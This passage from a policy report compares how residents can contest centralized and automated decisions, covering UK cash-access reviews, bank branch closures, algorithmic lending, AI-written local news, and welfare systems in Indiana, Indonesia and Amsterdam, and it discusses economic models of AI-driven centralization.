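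Most reviews change nothing. In an answer that UK Parliament (2026) published in June, the Treasury gave LINK's totals since January 2022.

| Outcome | Number | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No additional service recommended | 2,883 | 82% |
| Banking hub recommended | 280 | 8% |
| Other outcomes | About 350 | 10% |
| All reviews | 3,511 | 100% |

The Treasury did not separate reviews requested by residents from those prompted by branch closures, so the success rate for residents' requests is unknown. Subtracting the 2,200 closures leaves about 1,300 reviews, some of which will have followed other events, such as the loss of a cash machine. A recommended hub also takes time to open. LINK recommended its 250th in January 2026, a month after the 200th opened in Billericay, according to The Independent's *Location of 250th banking hub announced as Santander confirms closures*.

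LINK may consider a town's case and still refuse it, since many places still have a post office or another bank nearby. But residents may have trouble testing its reasoning. LINK publishes journey times and distances for each review, but its published reports do not explain how it takes geographic barriers and seasonal changes in population into account. People in a seaside town who think LINK has underestimated the summer crowds cannot see how much weight it gave them.

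The main difference between the scheme and an individual appeal is that a successful cash review gives everyone in town a new service, while a successful credit appeal gets one applicant a loan. Neither process changes the standard it applies. The government and the FCA decided how far people should have to travel, so a village that thinks three miles is too far for someone without a car has to take that up with its MP.

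LINK's review is also limited to whether people and businesses can deposit and withdraw cash, according to its *How we assess Cash Access*, so it cannot count the loss of a loan officer when a bank closes. Nguyen's work suggests that this loss cost small businesses more than the loss of cash services. Bankers at a hub can talk with customers, but the rules do not require banks to send them, and a visiting employee may have no authority to approve a loan.

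The government is now reviewing access to in-person banking more broadly. In its July 2026 response, LINK proposed assessing towns' need for in-person banking alongside their need for cash. It said people often ask for face-to-face help with fraud, a death in the family or a power of attorney. It expects most remaining branches to be in city centers in five to ten years, with hubs serving market towns and suburbs. LINK's list of services for the government to consider does not include lending.

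## What the cases share, where they differ, and which remedies would have worked

The table lists the answers to the five accountability questions for the seven cases, from bank branches to Amsterdam. The Indonesian row covers the neighborhoods where officials relied on the formula alone.

| Case | Who decided? | Whom could a resident ask? | Who could reverse the decision? | Who could change the rule? | Who bore the cost of a mistake? |
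|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch closures | Bank executives, usually after a merger | Another branch or head office | The executives | The executives, within banking law | Small firms near the closed branch |
| Automated lending | Designers of the score and the lender's managers | The lender | The lender, if it agreed to look again | The lender or the scoring company | Sound applicants who got no loan, and the lender when borrowers defaulted |
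| Newspapers and TV stations under new owners | The owner's head office | A local editor or news director, if one remained | The owner | The owner | Residents, including taxpayers whose town paid more to borrow |
| AI-written local news | The company running the tool | A local editor at McClatchy, an engineer in New York at Good Daily | The company, but not an outlet whose story it had copied | The company | Readers and people named in the stories |
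| Indiana | State staff, using files that contractors compiled | Whoever answered at the call center | An official at a hearing | The governor and the state agency | Families who lost food aid or health insurance |
| Indonesia | Statisticians who set the formula's weights | The neighborhood head, who had not drawn up the list | Nobody, once staff had posted the list | The national government | Poor households that got nothing |
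| Amsterdam | City staff, prompted by the model's flags | The city's welfare office | The employee who checked each flag | The mayor and aldermen | Applicants whom the city investigated for nothing |

In the lending and news cases, the company that made a decision could usually reverse it and change the rule behind it. A resident whom the company did not help had nobody else to ask. In Indiana, different people held these powers. A hearing official could restore one family's food aid but had no authority over the system that had refused it.

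### Removed, overruled or left to take the blame

Banks that closed branches removed the employees who knew their customers, and Indiana did the same when it replaced caseworkers with a queue of tasks. In other cases, local people stayed but lost the final say. Sinclair's news directors had to air segments from head office, and some of Credit2B's clients did not let their staff change the recommended credit line. In a third of the Indonesian neighborhoods, villagers ranked one another by poverty, and a formula then determined which of those ranked poorest got the money.

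Some people also had to answer for decisions they had not made. In 2008 Indonesian village leaders resigned rather than defend the lists to their neighbors, and McClatchy put reporters' names on text that a language model had rewritten. Residents may not notice this loss of accountability, because the person they have always complained to is still there.

Indiana's residents mainly lost a way to correct errors, such as a refusal over a lost fax. Better software and more staff could have prevented many of these errors. In Indonesia, much of the disagreement was about values, such as whether widows should come first. Researchers have measured errors far more thoroughly than whether decisions reflect a community's values. Measuring that requires asking residents what they want, and among these cases only the studies of cash aid did so systematically.

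Elected officials changed course more readily than companies did, though not quickly. Indiana's governor canceled the IBM contract only after federal officials had objected twice. An Amsterdam alderman ended Smart Check, and Indonesia's government let villages choose who received emergency cash during the pandemic. The companies gave way mostly to people with some power over them. McClatchy's unions won contract terms, and Nota closed its sites after reporters exposed them. These cases are weak evidence of how often this happens, since several became well known because they went wrong.

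### When head office gains from taking over

Owners may centralize just to save money, but AI can give them another reason. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among local people who cannot pass most of it on. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens when AI makes such knowledge easy to copy.

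The model has two local managers and a headquarters, as a chain of cafés might. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighborhood likes, but no contract can fully specify that effort. She has more reason to make it if she owns the café, because she then benefits even if she falls out with headquarters. As long as the knowledge stays in her head, local ownership produces more, because it strengthens her incentive without changing that of headquarters.

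AI changes this when it can extract her knowledge from sales records, transcripts and similar data. Headquarters can then own the knowledge along with the café, and direct both cafés together. Whether this increases output depends on two numbers. The gain from coordination, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra hour of effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the hour's ordinary value she could achieve without headquarters.

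Suppose the hour is worth 1 when the manager and headquarters run her café together. The parties divide their earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. If the manager owns her café, she gains 1/6 from working with headquarters and α/2 from what she could do alone. If headquarters owns both cafés, she gains λ/6 and nothing from working alone. Her share of what all three parties produce together is the same either way, so central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

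If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so coordination must make her effort more than 60 percent more productive. At λ = 1.7, she gains 0.283 under central ownership and 0.267 under her own. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so both sides invest more and total earnings rise. At λ = 1.5, she gains only 0.25 under central ownership and will make less effort, but total earnings may still rise if headquarters invests enough extra to make up for it. Exceeding the threshold is therefore sufficient for central ownership to raise total earnings, but not necessary.

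AI also lets headquarters process more information. In a larger version of the model with 100 identical branches, where α is again 0.2, a headquarters that can track only 50 branches needs a λ above 2.41. If AI lets it track all 100, the threshold falls to 1.20.

Companies can centralize local decisions without modern AI. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told store managers when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The cases only partly fit the model in which a central system copies local knowledge and then replaces the people who held it. Merged banks closed branches without first recording what their loan officers knew, and small-business lending stayed down for years. Indiana moved its welfare cases into a queue, which divided what one caseworker had known about a family among many workers.

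An owner can do this because some of the loss falls on other people. The model's parties are managers and a headquarters, and they choose the arrangement that earns them the most together. Residents appear only as customers whose tastes are worth knowing. If a bank refuses a sound borrower, the model includes the bank's lost profit but not the borrower's own loss. An arrangement can therefore be efficient in the model even if nobody has to explain anything to the people it affects. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss accountability separately, writing that whether centralization is a political problem depends mostly on "how power is made accountable."

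In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their paper, Goldfarb argues that AI could also move decisions away from headquarters. A franchise's headquarters has hard-to-copy knowledge too, about marketing and supply chains, while much of what its local managers do is already in the franchise manual. If AI gave a restaurant owner the headquarters' expertise, she might not need the franchise. Goldfarb also expects AI to let one person do the work of a department, if access is widespread and several developers compete.

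Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but expect control to be centralized where coordination brings large gains. Local news offers some support for Goldfarb, since two friends in Maine use a language model to cover council meetings in about 20 towns. But his argument also concerns who can run a business. One part-time attorney runs the Daily News papers for three Californian cities. Ownership is decentralized in a sense, but readers in Oakland have no more say.

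### Whether AI erodes institutions by design

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), by the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey, makes the much broader claim that AI damages the rule of law, universities, journalism and democracy even when people use it as intended. The paper's definition of AI covers language models, predictive systems and automated decisions.

They describe three ways this happens:

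- **Expertise.** People who hand tasks to software lose practice, and experienced staff no longer pass on what they know. When the software is wrong, somebody has to spend time catching its mistakes, as reporters at the Sacramento Bee had to.
- **Decisions.** Designers build moral choices into the software, and the people working with it can no longer see the rule, argue about it or refuse to apply it.
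- **Isolation.** People deal with one another less, so they get less practice at settling disagreements and have less sense of a shared purpose.

To illustrate the second, Hartzog and Silbey imagine the government telling a taxpayer that its AI system found she owes $100,000, although nobody can say how. They credit Ari Waldman with observing that AI may move human judgment to the people who design the system instead of replacing it. Bovens and Zouridis described the same shift in the Dutch grants office, so this part of the argument has good support. The claim about isolation has less support, since Indonesian villagers liked the community method just as much where their neighborhood head had invited only a handful of people to the meeting.

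Hartzog and Silbey doubt that design safeguards meant to keep people answerable for what AI does will last when people face pressure to make money or finish quickly. Indiana's call center workers responded to such pressure by recommending early refusals to make their work look timely.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that they never say what they are comparing AI with. In his abstract, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he says they seem to have ideal institutions in mind. But a person who cannot afford a lawyer may be choosing between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. In Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, Paul Horwitz points out that Perlman used Claude to help draft his response. Horwitz describes the disagreement as between weighing harms against benefits and taking precautions against a loss that might be irreversible.

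Researchers compared the software with what people had actually been doing, and the answer to Perlman's question differed in each case. Automation helped Black-owned firms get pandemic loans that human processing had denied them. In Indonesia, the formula made about as many errors as the meetings but left residents less satisfied. In Indiana, enrollment fell furthest where the new system had replaced county offices that the governor had called the worst in the country. These results are too mixed for a verdict on AI "by design." Some of the damage also seems reversible. Wu and Meyer found no lasting loss of cash aid from Indiana's system, although some of the fall in Medicaid enrollment may have persisted.

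In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praises Hartzog and Silbey's paper but thinks its title should say "Generative AI," since the critique applies to current approaches, not every possible one. That change would exclude some of the strongest evidence for their worry, such as the harm Indiana caused with software that followed simple rules.

### Missing documents, a wrong sentence and a refused loan

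A local rule applies before a decision is made, while an appeal comes afterwards and helps only people who know to ask for one. This distinction mattered a great deal in Indiana.

Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* lists the burdens that the new system imposed, including zero tolerance for errors and a demand that people resubmit every document. Suppose an eligible family faxes 25 pages and the processing center loses 2 percent of all pages at random. The chance that every page arrives is 0.98^25, or about 60 percent, so the agency would refuse roughly 400 of every 1,000 such families. If a local rule required staff to phone each of these families and let it resend the missing pages, only about 10 would still fail. Real losses probably came in batches, so these figures only illustrate how harsh a zero-tolerance rule can be. Calling families would also have added 400 calls per 1,000 applications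 to a system that could not answer its phones. A county would have needed the state's permission to adopt the local rule, because the state ran the programs under federal rules.

Indiana residents already had a right to appeal, and some regained their benefits that way. But the agency did not tell them which document was missing, and according to the ACLU it sometimes sent the letters to the wrong address. The Indiana Supreme Court noted that anyone who went into a hearing unprepared had no constitutional right to a second one. It ruled in 2012, more than two years after the state had canceled the system. The court also discussed an older Massachusetts food stamp case, in which households could keep their existing level of benefits by requesting a hearing. That protection makes a slow appeal much less harmful, but it doesn't help families applying for the first time.

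At the Sacramento Bee, the reporters' review did not catch a sentence that mixed up Eric Swalwell's accusers, and the paper published no correction. A stricter newsroom rule, such as barring the AI tool from stories with several anonymous accusers, would have prevented the error. An appeal would probably not have helped, because the European rights to an explanation cover decisions about a person, not sentences in a news story. The women involved were probably the only readers who could have recognized the mix-up and complained.

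Local staff can catch mistakes that a distant editor would miss. The Stranger's *The McClatchy News Group Is Pushing AI. Their Union Is Pushing Back* reports that union members at the Tri-City Herald in Washington reviewed dozens of published AI-made items and found errors in many. One item confused Point Ruston, a waterfront development, with the city of Ruston. An editor could add a line to the tool's instructions to prevent this. But the line would also turn a reporter's knowledge into something the company can copy and keep, which makes the person on the spot dispensable in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. Locally written rules therefore protect a community better if the community also keeps the power to change them.

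For a refused loan, the right remedy depends on why the lender refused.

| Reason for the refusal | Would a local rule help? | Would an appeal help? |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's record contains a mistake | Not much | Yes, if the notice identifies the record |
| The record is right, but recent good news is missing from it | Yes, if it sends such cases to a loan officer | Only if the reviewer may depart from the score |
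| The applicant would repay, but belongs to a group with a high default rate | Yes, if someone covers the lender's losses | Probably not, because the lender has followed its own rule |
| The owner's race influenced the decision | Only if it requires the lender to compare results by race | Rarely, because one refusal does not reveal the pattern |

Company A, the Chinese copper firm, was negotiating a rescue that did not appear in its record. It got its loan because officers could change its rating. If a scoring program had refused the loan, most of the new appeal rights would not have applied, because the GDPR protects individuals and Colorado's law protects consumers. Small firms depend more on soft information than mortgage borrowers do, but they have weaker rights to have it considered.

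### Losses that neither remedy reaches

A business owner whose bank branch has closed may never apply for a loan, in which case there is no refusal to appeal and no local rule applies. A British town can request a review of its access to cash, but not of its access to credit.

Newspaper layoffs are similar. *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (Noveck, 2026) describes a September memo in which McClatchy told staff that it could not keep paying for reporting that interested too few subscribers. According to the union, the layoffs left no reporter in Tacoma assigned to the county government, city hall or schools. Mills Rodrigo adds that the Tri-City Herald lost its only Spanish-speaking reporter. Even a perfect AI policy and a prompt complaints desk would not restore coverage of local government and schools.

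Subscriber interest is also a poor measure of what such a reporter is worth to a town. If scrutiny keeps borrowing costs down, as Gao and colleagues found, every taxpayer benefits, including those who never read the paper, and McClatchy cannot charge them for it. Public money for reporting, or a duty to serve a particular place like the one American banks have where they keep branches, would address that problem more directly than any right to complain about an article.

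Neither remedy works well where nobody is in a position to notice a mistake. Residents of a county without a newspaper are often in that situation, and so are Black business owners when a lender's discrimination can be seen only by comparing many applications.
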